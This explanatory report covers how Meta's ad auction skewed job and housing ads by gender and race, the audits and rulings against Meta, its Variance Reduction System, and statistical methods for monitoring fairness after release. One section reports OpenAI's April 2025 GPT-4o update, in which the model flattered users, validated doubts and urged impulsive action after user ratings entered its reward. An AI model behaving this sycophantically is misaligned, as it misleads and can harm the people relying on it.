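Much of the evidence that automated systems create or enlarge group differences comes from simulations and laboratory tests. Facebook's job and housing advertisements are the best-documented case in a system that the public uses. Campaigners and researchers measured who saw the advertisements. Facebook's owner, Meta, built a fix under a settlement with the US government, and two European equality bodies later ruled against the company.

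### How the auction picks an audience

An advertiser on Facebook sets a budget and describes the people it wants to reach, such as all adults in one city. Meta decides which of them see the advertisement. Whenever a user is about to reach an advertising slot, Meta's software runs an instant auction among the advertisements aimed at that user, and the one with the highest value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

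total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. The quality score rates the advertisement's content, including its image and text. Advertisers generally let Meta bid for them, so Meta's models produce the bid as well as these two numbers, and the advertiser sees none of the three.

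Suppose a garage wants to hire a mechanic and advertises to equal numbers of men and women. It bids €1 per click and has a quality score of 0. Meta's model predicts that 2.4 per cent of men and 1.6 per cent of women will click, so the advertisement is worth 2.4 cents in an auction for a man and 1.6 cents in an auction for a woman. If the best rival advertisement is equally likely to be worth any amount between 1 and 3 cents, the garage wins 70 per cent of the auctions for men and 30 per cent of those for women. The audience is then 70 per cent male, although it would be only 60 per cent male if people saw the advertisement in proportion to their chance of clicking. If the best rival advertisement were always worth 2 cents, only men would see the garage's advertisement.

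The garage did not restrict who could see its advertisement, and the model's predictions may be accurate. The model learns from clicks, and people's clicks reflect existing ideas about who does which job. Wrong predictions can also persist. If the model wrongly estimated women's click rate at below 1 per cent, the garage would never win an auction to show its advertisement to a woman, and the model would get no evidence of its mistake. A hiring system that stops hiring from a group has the same problem.

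Most of this is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, although the system acts, observes clicks and changes its later choices. The estimated action rate is a prediction that a supervised model can learn from records of who clicked. The skew comes from selecting viewers based on these predictions and then retraining on the results. Some part of the system may also explore or learn directly from rewards. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta did not answer CNN's questions in 2023 about how it trains the algorithm. The documented use of reinforcement learning is in the fix for this skew.

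### Testing with paired advertisements

An advertisement may reach mostly women because the advertiser chose that audience or because more women were online that day, so a skewed audience does not prove that the platform caused the skew. Imana and colleagues credit Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) with the first method for separating these causes. An auditor runs two advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and intended audience but different content. The settings and the time of day affect both equally, so if one reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the difference must come from how the platform delivers them.

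Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an advertisement, so auditors use public voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race. They upload a list of voters as the intended audience and arrange it so that a viewer's location reveals their race. The 2019 audit found that delivery was skewed by gender and race. Later audits found skews in job and education advertisements that may violate American anti-discrimination law.

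Global Witness, a campaign organisation, tested the system with advertisements for real vacancies in 2022 and 2023 in six countries, including France and the Netherlands. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, averaged across countries, men made up 90.9 per cent of the people who saw advertisements for stereotypically male jobs, and women 78.6 per cent of those who saw advertisements for stereotypically female ones. Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a notice from the complainants' lawyers, reports wider gaps for some jobs, with 97 per cent of showings of receptionist advertisements going to women and 96 per cent of showings of mechanic advertisements going to men.

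The tests are good evidence that Meta's delivery system sorted people by gender. Meta does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender, so advertisers did not cause the difference that way. A general difference in how much men and women use Facebook cannot explain the results, since it would skew every vacancy in the same direction.

They do not show whether the system amplified a difference in the strict sense. Most mechanics are men, so an audience that is 96 per cent male might roughly match the workforce. Testing for amplification would require comparing the skew in the audience with the skew in people's interest, and only Meta has the click data for that. The garage example shows that the auction can enlarge a difference in interest, but the size of this effect on Facebook is unknown.

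### The Dutch ruling

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 on a complaint by Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation. It found that Meta Ireland, which manages Facebook advertising in Europe, had committed "prohibited discrimination on the grounds of gender", as translated in HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*. The institute classed the discrimination as indirect.

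According to Prakken d'Oliveira's summary, the institute reasoned that showing vacancies to Facebook users is a service, so equal treatment law applies to it. Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut. Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs and, as Dotto quotes the ruling, did not refute that this "can promote stereotyping via the algorithm". The institute held that Meta has a duty to monitor how much stereotyping occurs and to neutralise it, and had not shown that it did so.

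This reasoning suits a system that learns from clicks. The complainants did not have to explain how the algorithm worked or prove that anyone at Meta intended the result. Deleting gender from the inputs might not be enough either, because proxies for it would remain.

Meta declined to comment on the ruling. In 2023 it had told CNN that it does not allow advertisers to target job advertisements by gender, but Global Witness's complaint was about how Meta itself chooses who sees the advertisements. In *Courts push back on Meta's legal strategy*, an opinion piece published by Context, Global Witness also cites the case as an example of Meta disputing local bodies' authority to hear claims against it.

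The ruling is not legally binding, but a court that heard the case would have to consider it. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer whom Dotto interviewed, said the ruling could lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change particular algorithms.

### The French ruling

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, came to the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. Global Witness and two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, had brought the complaint. The authority wrote that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (quoted in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*).

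The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) explains the decision without naming Meta. In the complainants' tests, women made up 94 per cent of the audience for a childcare job and men 85 per cent of the audience for a pilot's job. If equal numbers of men and women were eligible to see the childcare job, a man was about 6 per cent as likely as a woman to see it. The authority considered these results, together with research on discriminatory algorithms, enough to presume indirect discrimination. It found harm to both sexes, since each misses vacancies in jobs done mostly by the other. Women may lose more, because the male-dominated jobs may pay better.

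The authority recommended that Meta take whatever measures would make its job advertisements non-discriminatory, and gave it three months. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that the authority addressed the recommendation to both Meta Ireland and Facebook France. Meta rejected the ruling in November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). A spokesperson said the company disagreed and was assessing its options.

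This decision is not binding either. When somebody ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur des droits can formally instruct them to act by a deadline. If they still do nothing, it can name them in a special report in France's official gazette. It can also submit its analysis to a court hearing a related case.

The three months after the decision ended in January 2026. The authority's annual report, published in April, ends its account of the case with the recommendation and mentions no change by Meta or further step against the company. The report does record compliance in other cases. For example, a university dropped a minimum-income rule for applicants to a teaching post.

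### A binding settlement in the United States

Meta had accepted a binding remedy in the United States three years earlier, but only for housing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the department sued on 21 June 2022, alleging that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw housing advertisements. A court approved a settlement six days later.

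Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also stopped offering housing advertisers its Special Ad Audience tool, which identified people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Meta had made changes after an earlier settlement with a fair housing group in 2019, but Imana and colleagues cite an audit that still found demographic bias in the tool. Meta also agreed to develop the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct disparities in who sees housing advertisements.

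The settlement defines the disparity with two sets of percentages. A group's eligible ratio is based on the people who fit the advertiser's targeting criteria. It is the group's share of all the advertising impressions that these people received from any advertiser over the previous 30 days, where an impression is one showing of one advertisement. The group's delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the advertisement in question. The variance is then

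variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

with the sum taken over all groups. Despite the name, this is not the variance used in statistics. It is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two distributions to match. Here is an invented example for race:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
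| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| White | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 24 points, and the variance is half that, 12 per cent. Moving 12 of every 100 impressions from white users to the other three groups would bring it to zero. If men and women had equal eligible ratios in the French test, the variance would be 35 per cent for the pilot's job and 44 per cent for the childcare job.

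### How the Variance Reduction System learns

The engineers who built the system describe it in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). When a housing advertisement enters an auction, the system works as follows:

1. It looks up a list of numbers that summarises the user's behaviour. A separate model, trained on clicks, produces this list without using race or gender as an input.
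2. It checks which groups have so far received too few or too many of the advertisement's impressions.
3. A controller uses this information to decide whether to raise the advertiser's bid for this user. In one version it can also lower the bid.
4. The auction goes ahead with the changed bid, and the system updates its count of impressions.

The controller has to learn which users to favour without data on any individual's race or gender. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, which introduces errors, and the controller receives only noisy totals for batches of impressions. Its reward after each batch is the number of impressions that went to under-served groups minus the number that went to over-served groups. If women are under-served and a batch of ten impressions reaches seven women and three men, the reward is 4.

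This total does not show which of the ten users were women. The controller therefore learns a function that gives each user a value, so that the values in a batch add up to that batch's reward. Over many batches, users who behave like members of the under-served group get higher values. The controller raises the bid for users with a positive value.

Timmaraju and colleagues compare this to a contextual bandit, because raising one bid does not affect which user arrives next. The system has separate controllers for gender and race, and it raises a bid only if both select that action. They train each controller on simulated auctions in which it acts at random, then keep its policy fixed. The system has actions, rewards and a policy, but it does not plan ahead or learn continuously from live auctions.

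The repair depends on the same kind of hidden information that can cause the problem. The controller can change the gender balance of an audience only if the summary of a user's behaviour contains information about gender. Its success is therefore evidence that behaviour on Meta's platforms contains proxies for gender and, to some extent, race, even after engineers remove both from the inputs.

In a two-week test on live traffic, the version that could raise and lower bids cut the share of housing advertisements with a gender variance above 10 per cent by about 76 per cent. For race, the reduction was 54 per cent. When the system could only raise bids, the reductions were 54 per cent for gender and 30 per cent for race. All these results were worse than in simulation, where the version that could raise and lower bids had achieved reductions of 92 per cent for gender and 68 per cent for race.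 The engineers attribute the gap to the demands of running the system live and to differences between simulated and real auctions.

### Targets and reported results

The settlement does not require every advertisement to have a low variance. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the percentage of housing advertisements that must stay below a threshold, and called this percentage coverage. The targets rose over time. The table compares them with Meta's results for January to April 2023, the first reporting period, as given in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023). It covers advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions:

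| Requirement | First target | Meta's first result | Later target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender variance of at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Gender variance of at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Race variance of at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Race variance of at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Meta met all the first targets, including slightly lower ones for advertisements with at least 300 impressions. Even the later targets allow 19 per cent of the larger group of advertisements to have a race variance above 10 per cent.

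Guidehouse, a consultancy proposed and paid by Meta and approved by the Justice Department, recalculated the coverage and got exactly the same percentages. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence about who saw the advertisements, because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and does not run test advertisements. Imana and colleagues point out that it also receives no information about costs.

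The random noise that Meta adds to protect users' privacy also affects the figures. Guidehouse tested this effect on invented data for which it could calculate the variance without noise. The noise raised the average variance from 5.0 to 6.7 per cent and lowered coverage at the 10 per cent threshold from 96.0 to 85.3 per cent, so on average it probably makes Meta's results look worse than they are. But for one invented advertisement, the calculated variance ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 per cent over 30 runs on the same data, so the figure for any single advertisement is unreliable.

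### Equal shares of a smaller audience

An advertisement can meet the variance target without giving more people a chance to see it. The garage example shows how, if 1,000 men and 1,000 women each pass through one auction:

| Treatment of the bid | Men who see it | Women who see it | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 700 | 300 | 20% |
| Raised by half for women | 700 | 700 | 0% |
| Cut by a third for men | 300 | 300 | 0% |

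Raising the bid for women and cutting the bid for men both achieve perfect balance. Raising the bid for women reaches 400 more of them, but the garage has to win auctions it used to lose, so a fixed budget might run out early. Cutting the bid for men deprives 400 men of the advertisement and helps no women. Researchers call this second result levelling down, and the settlement's targets don't prevent it.

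Counting impressions rather than people creates another gap. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the advertisement's gender variance is zero because each gender received 100 impressions.

The targets also give every advertisement above the minimum size the same weight, so one with a million impressions counts no more than one with a thousand. Meta could therefore meet the 81 per cent target for race by correcting only the smaller advertisements. To estimate the effect, Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political advertisements, whose reach Meta publishes. The largest 19 per cent, the share that the target would let Meta leave uncorrected, accounted for 79 per cent of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta corrects only the smaller advertisements.

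To find out what the VRS does in practice, the researchers ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements and declared one of each pair to be about housing, which switches the system on. The advertisements were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, not housing, because Meta may reject a housing advertisement that is not declared as one. Each advertisement had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and targeted 30,000 voters, balanced by race and gender.

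The system made audiences more alike by race. The race variance was above 10 per cent in all 18 comparisons without the system, but below 10 per cent in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5 per cent. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements that used the system. This may make those advertisements look somewhat closer to the target than they were, but it cannot explain the large gap between the two sets. The tests provide weaker evidence about gender, because the variance was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 cases without the system.

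With the system on, advertisements reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0 per cent more. The hair product advertisement reached fewer women and fewer men in four of six comparisons. In one of those four, it reached 202 fewer women and 126 fewer men.

The direction of these effects is fairly well supported, but their size may differ for real housing advertisements with larger budgets. The two advertisements in each pair may also have faced different competition, because they went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. The campaigns lasted only a day, while Timmaraju and colleagues found that the system's overall results usually took two weeks to stabilise.

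In the same kind of test, Imana and colleagues tried a simpler approach, dividing the $20 equally among four separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person, than a single campaign with the VRS. The extra cost therefore results from Meta's design and is not necessary for fairness.

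This approach would be harder to copy than the experiment suggests. The settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target by race or sex, and most advertisers do not know the race of their audience. The researchers suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers. But dividing a budget explicitly by race could itself lead to a claim of disparate treatment. The VRS makes such a claim less likely because its controller does not receive individual users' race.

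### Job advertisements and the end of court oversight

Meta also applies the VRS to job and credit advertisements in the United States, although the settlement does not require it to. Imana and colleagues tested this by declaring the hair product advertisement to be about housing, jobs or credit:

| Declared as | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None of these | 60–65% |
| Jobs or credit | 55–60% |
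| Housing | 43–44% |

Black users made up an estimated 42 per cent of the eligible audience. The system brought their share of the actual audience close to that figure when the advertisement was classified as housing, but made little difference when it was classified as jobs or credit. The test used one advertisement with three repetitions, so it cannot establish how the system treats job advertisements in general, but it suggests that Meta sets looser limits where no agreement requires strict ones.

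That matters for the European cases, which concern job advertisements. Dotto reports that Global Witness called it "outrageous" that Meta had not applied its American changes worldwide. But if Meta brought the voluntary American version to France and the Netherlands, the audience for a pilot or childcare job advertisement might change only slightly. A regulator would have to require the system and also set a variance limit, preferably one that counts people instead of impressions.

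Court oversight of the housing settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Guidehouse's first report and the tests by Imana and colleagues date from before then, when Meta still had enforceable targets. The weak results for job and credit advertisements are a reason to test housing advertisements again now. An outside auditor could do this for $20 an advertisement, without Meta's cooperation.

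## How operators detect these failures after release

The company that runs a learning system can see much more than an auditor who buys test advertisements, because it has access to every decision, every reward and often the model itself. But it can honestly pass all its own tests and still release a harmful version.

The policy may change after the test, through continued learning or a new release. Users also differ from testers and from one another. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives the example of teachers planning lessons with the same model that programmers use very differently, so a test built around one group's requests may reveal little about how the model handles the other's. Some harms appear only when many decisions are examined together.

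Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, treat fairness as something to check while a system runs, instead of once on a fixed dataset. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's semi-automated hiring system, supports this with operational records in which disparities varied over time. A single periodic assessment could therefore have been misleading.

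### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the mixture of reward signals the company uses in training. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

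Invented numbers show how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. The main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.3, user ratings favour the flattering answer by 0.5, and each change moves a quarter of the total weight from the main reward to user ratings:

| Changes made | Weight of user ratings | Reward advantage of the honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | +0.30 |
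| Either one alone | 25% | +0.10 |
| Both | 50% | −0.10 |

A developer who tests the changes separately will find that honesty still pays in both cases.

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good. So did its A/B test, which compared ratings and usage from a small number of people using the new version with those from other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to launch the model.

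The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also the new reward. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well on it.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday 27 April could see that something was wrong. *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that users had complained about the model's tone. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

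In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let volunteers try some updates early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results were good.

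Three days is close to the fastest an operator can hope to detect a failure, because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week and could see when it flattered them. An applicant who is moved down a ranked list does not see it happen, so the operator has to measure the rankings to detect the problem.

### Comparing selection rates

The simplest method is to track the adverse impact ratio, which requires only a log of decisions and each person's group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 warrants a closer look.

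The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, American federal guidance from 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed rescinding them. The National Law Review reported that a final decision was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared at the time of its report. Experts quoted by Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, advise employers to keep doing the analysis anyway. The ratio would work the same way as a statistical screen even if the guidelines were rescinded.

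Its main weakness is random error. If a system selects 10 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women, the ratio is exactly 0.8. The number of people needed in each group to detect that gap reliably is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the groups' rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap when it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 men and 3,200 women. An employer with 50 applicants from each group a week would need 64 weeks. If it retrained its system monthly, it would be averaging over some 15 different policies by then.

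Small samples can also fail the four-fifths rule by chance. With 100 people in each group and a true selection rate of 10 per cent for both, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's in 59 per cent of samples. In very large samples, the rule can miss real differences. Among 100,000 men and 100,000 women, selection rates of 10 and 9.5 per cent almost certainly reflect a real difference, but the ratio is 0.95, which passes the rule.

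An operator has to consider both the size of a fairness gap and the strength of the evidence for it. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) combine these with the size of the groups and the setting to recommend one of four responses: correct the system, collect more data, keep monitoring, or do nothing for now. In their simulations, this reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by 19.2 per cent compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. The reduction in a real company would depend on how serious it considers false alarms and missed biases to be.

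The choice of measure can also decide the answer. A well-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for every group. Both statements can be true at once. In this invented example, 60 per cent of people rated high-risk reoffend, as do 10 per cent of those rated low-risk, in both groups:

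| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Rated high-risk (reoffend) | 80 (48) | 20 (12) |
| Rated low-risk (reoffend) | 20 (2) | 80 (8) |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high-risk | 32 of 50, or 64% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

The gap arises because more people in group A reoffend. An operator should settle which measure matters, and why, before looking at the results.

An operator must also decide where in the process to measure selection rates. If a ranking system, a recruiter and an interviewer each select women at 0.9 times the rate of men, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.73. *Applied and Filtered* likewise concludes that testing only the automated parts of a hiring system is not enough.

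Even a complete count leaves out people who stopped applying because the system served their group badly. It also does not show why a gap exists. If the recorded outcome is biased, as medical spending was, a comparison that uses it will be biased too.

### Checking repeatedly without constant false alarms

If an operator tests a perfectly fair system every month at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²). With weekly tests, the chance is 93 per cent. A team that receives so many false alarms will probably start to ignore alarms altogether.

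One correction is to make each test stricter than the last by halving the permitted false-alarm rate. By the twelfth test, that rate is only about 1 in 82,000, so a real bias that develops late in the year could go unnoticed for a long time.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that an operator can check after every decision. An imaginary sceptic starts with €1 and bets that the system is unfair. After each pair of one man and one woman, the test multiplies the sceptic's wealth by

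1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)

A result is 1 if the system selects the person and 0 otherwise. The test sets the stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5, using only earlier results. With a stake of 0.4, the wealth grows by 40 per cent if the system selects only the man, shrinks by 40 per cent if it selects only the woman, and otherwise stays the same.

If the system is fair, gains and losses are equally likely, so the expected wealth stays at €1. A probability theorem then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches €20 to 5 per cent. An operator that raises the alarm at €20 therefore has at most that chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life, however often it checks.

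Continuous checking finds large gaps quickly but still needs a lot of data to find small ones. If the system selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the wealth reaches €20 after about 75 pairs on average at this stake. If the rates are 10 and 8 per cent, reaching €20 takes roughly 2,500 pairs even at the best stake, and more if the test must first estimate that stake.

Chugg and colleagues compared the methods on credit, census and insurance data. Repeated tests without a correction produced far too many false alarms. The betting test kept its false alarm rate within the set limit and was almost always the fastest at any given rate of false alarms. It also detected the change when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The guarantee of eventual detection only covers gaps that persist, so the test may miss a gap that opens for a while and then closes.

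In another method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), the operator adds each week's measured gap, minus a tolerated amount, to a running total and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points and an alarm above 6, a steady gap of 3 points sets off the alarm in the seventh week. An operator that judged each week separately and reacted only to gaps above 5 points would miss that gap.

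Few tools can detect these failures after release. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures on live data but judges each period separately, and that two popular free toolkits test a model at a single point in time. It proposes CUSUM, which accumulates deviations across periods, as an open alternative. A lower alarm threshold finds problems sooner but causes more false alarms, so *KAISEN* (2026), which applies CUSUM to medical risk models, reports both the average time between false alarms and the detection delay. Its developers call it a first probe, not a validated clinical tool.

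*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) cites research showing that separate checks of race and sex can miss problems in combined groups. For example, a system could select 10 per cent of Black women, 30 per cent of Black men, 30 per cent of white women and 10 per cent of white men. If the four groups are equally large, the selection rate is 20 per cent for each race and each sex, so neither check would reveal a disparity. But checking combined groups requires more tests. Four racial groups, two sexes and three age bands make 24 combinations. With 24 independent tests at the 5 per cent significance level, a fair system would have a 71 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and the smallest groups might contain only a handful of people.

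Runtime monitors check a system's decisions automatically. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents one that reads a stream of decisions and warns as soon as a fairness condition fails, for instance when two groups' selection rates differ by more than a set amount. The operator can choose a time window and can also set an assumed initial selection rate to keep a few early decisions from triggering a warning. If the assumed rate is 10 per cent and carries the weight of 50 decisions, a group with no selections among its first five members has an estimated rate of about 9 per cent, not zero.

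Baumeister and colleagues ran the tool on content moderation decisions that Google's Play Store reported to an EU database in December 2025. Software alone handled more than 90 per cent of the Italian and English cases throughout the month. The share for German cases often fell below 80 per cent but rose to almost 100 per cent at weekends, so an auditor who sampled only Saturdays would have missed the difference between the languages. The tool measured whether software alone made the decisions, not whether they were correct, so the result does not show that anyone received worse treatment.

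### Estimating race from a name and an address

None of these comparisons is possible without knowing people's groups, and many companies do not record race. American analysts often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. The inputs are a surname, an address and census tables, and the output is a probability for each racial group:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

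If half the people with a given surname are Black and half are white, and someone with that surname lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) puts the odds that the person is Black at three to one, a probability of 75 per cent.

The operator should keep each person's estimated race as a probability. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes a working system that uses BISG, cites research showing that assigning each person to their most likely group causes more error. The BISG formula also assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group, which is probably false.

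*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG misclassifies 15.1 per cent of people in Florida's voter records, and that it often labels members of minorities in affluent areas as white. Such errors can distort a measured gap in either direction. In this invented example, a lender approves 80 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants:

| Labels | Approval rate, labelled white | Approval rate, labelled Black | Measured gap |
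|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 15% of each group mislabelled at random | 77% | 63% | 14 points |
| 30 affluent Black applicants labelled white, 24 of them approved | 80% | 51% | 29 points |

Random errors in classifying applicants by race mix the groups and make them look more alike. They raise the adverse impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.82, so a lender that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass. Errors concentrated among affluent Black applicants remove the most successful people from the Black group and make the gap look larger than it is.

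Studies of real data disagree in the same way. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites mortgage research in which BISG tended to overstate racial gaps, and other work in which it often understated them. *STRATA* cites research on small-business lending in which the errors changed measured approval gaps by up to 43 per cent.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the standard estimate is unbiased only if race has no further connection with the outcome once surname, address and the other recorded facts are known. A system that reacts to dialect would probably violate this condition, because two people with the same surname and address may write differently. The method is therefore less reliable for detecting dialect discrimination, which is among the kinds operators most need to find.

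A more cautious approach is to report a range. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that estimated group membership is generally not enough to determine a gap between groups exactly. If 90 of 100 applicants from an area are Black and the lender approves 60 of the 100, then between 50 and 60 of those approvals went to Black applicants. The lender can conclude from these totals only that their approval rate was between 56 and 67 per cent.

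Meta's Variance Reduction System relies on estimates of users' race. An operator that can ask a random sample of users about their race, with their consent, can compare the answers with its estimates to check how far off they are.

### Recording probabilities and keeping some decisions random

To find out how low-scoring applicants would have done, the operator can give every applicant some chance of an interview and record that chance at the time of the decision. It then divides each interviewed applicant's result by the recorded chance, so that someone who had a 5 per cent chance counts as 20 people. Statisticians call this Horvitz-Thompson weighting.

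Here is how it would work for 1,000 older applicants, where success means a good interview:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Recorded chance of an interview | 90% | 5% |
| Interviews | 180 | 40 |
| Successes | 108 | 16 |
| Successes ÷ recorded chance | 120 | 320 |

The success rate among the people interviewed is 124 out of 220, or 56 per cent. The weighted total is 440 out of 1,000, or 44 per cent, which is the better estimate for older applicants as a whole. It includes about 320 suitable people whom the system normally rejects.

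The operator can use the same records to evaluate a policy it has never tried. It multiplies each recorded result by the new policy's probability of making the same decision, divided by the recorded probability. For a policy that gives everybody a 50 per cent chance, this calculation predicts 60 successes among the employer's high scorers and 160 among its low scorers.

Henderson and colleagues describe a similar need at the US Internal Revenue Service, which audits between 0.5 and 1.1 per cent of individual tax returns a year. The agency wants to audit the people who owe the most, but it must also reliably estimate the total unpaid tax. A simple average of the audits would be wrong because the agency chose them for their likely yield. Averages are also biased when a system chooses its next case based on earlier results, as in the hiring example, where one early failure permanently excluded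 a group.

Operators can also detect a small gap much sooner from recorded probabilities than from decisions. Cano and colleagues compare decisions to coin tosses and distinguish the fairness of the results from the fairness of the coin. If a system gives men an average 10 per cent chance of selection and women 8 per cent, an operator that sees only who was selected needs 3,200 people in each group to detect the gap. An operator that sees the probabilities needs about 100, if individuals' chances within each group typically differ from the average by 5 percentage points. This advantage disappears if the system always picks the top scorer, because every probability is then 0 or 1.

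Small probabilities make the weighted estimates unstable. Three more successes among the 40 low scorers would raise the estimate for all older applicants by 6 percentage points. Chugg and colleagues allow for such weights in their betting test, but the test takes longer to detect a gap with them. A randomised share also exposes real people to the consequences of exploration. The calculation cannot correct a biased measure of success, so if interviewers mark older people down, the weighted estimate will include that bias.

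### Running the same application twice

An operator can test whether a model reacts to a name without waiting for thousands of applicants. It can take real applications, make two versions of each that differ only in a signal of group membership, and run both through the current model. This takes fewer cases because everything else in each pair is the same. If the model accepts only the man's version in 3 per cent of pairs and only the woman's in 1 per cent, the gap is again 2 percentage points, but about 780 pairs are enough to detect it with the same reliability as before.

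The analysis uses McNemar's test, which ignores pairs in which both versions got the same decision. If the model favours one version in b pairs and the other in c pairs, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). With 60 pairs favouring one version and 30 favouring the other, the statistic is 10. A fair model would produce a value at least this large by chance in about one in 640 tests.

Choosing which signals to test is harder. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this step:

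1. A language model reads 30 example applications and suggests characteristics that might influence a decision.
2. Another model writes two versions of each test application, one with the characteristic and one without it.
3. The model under test decides both, and software applies McNemar's test with a threshold that becomes stricter as the number of suggestions grows.
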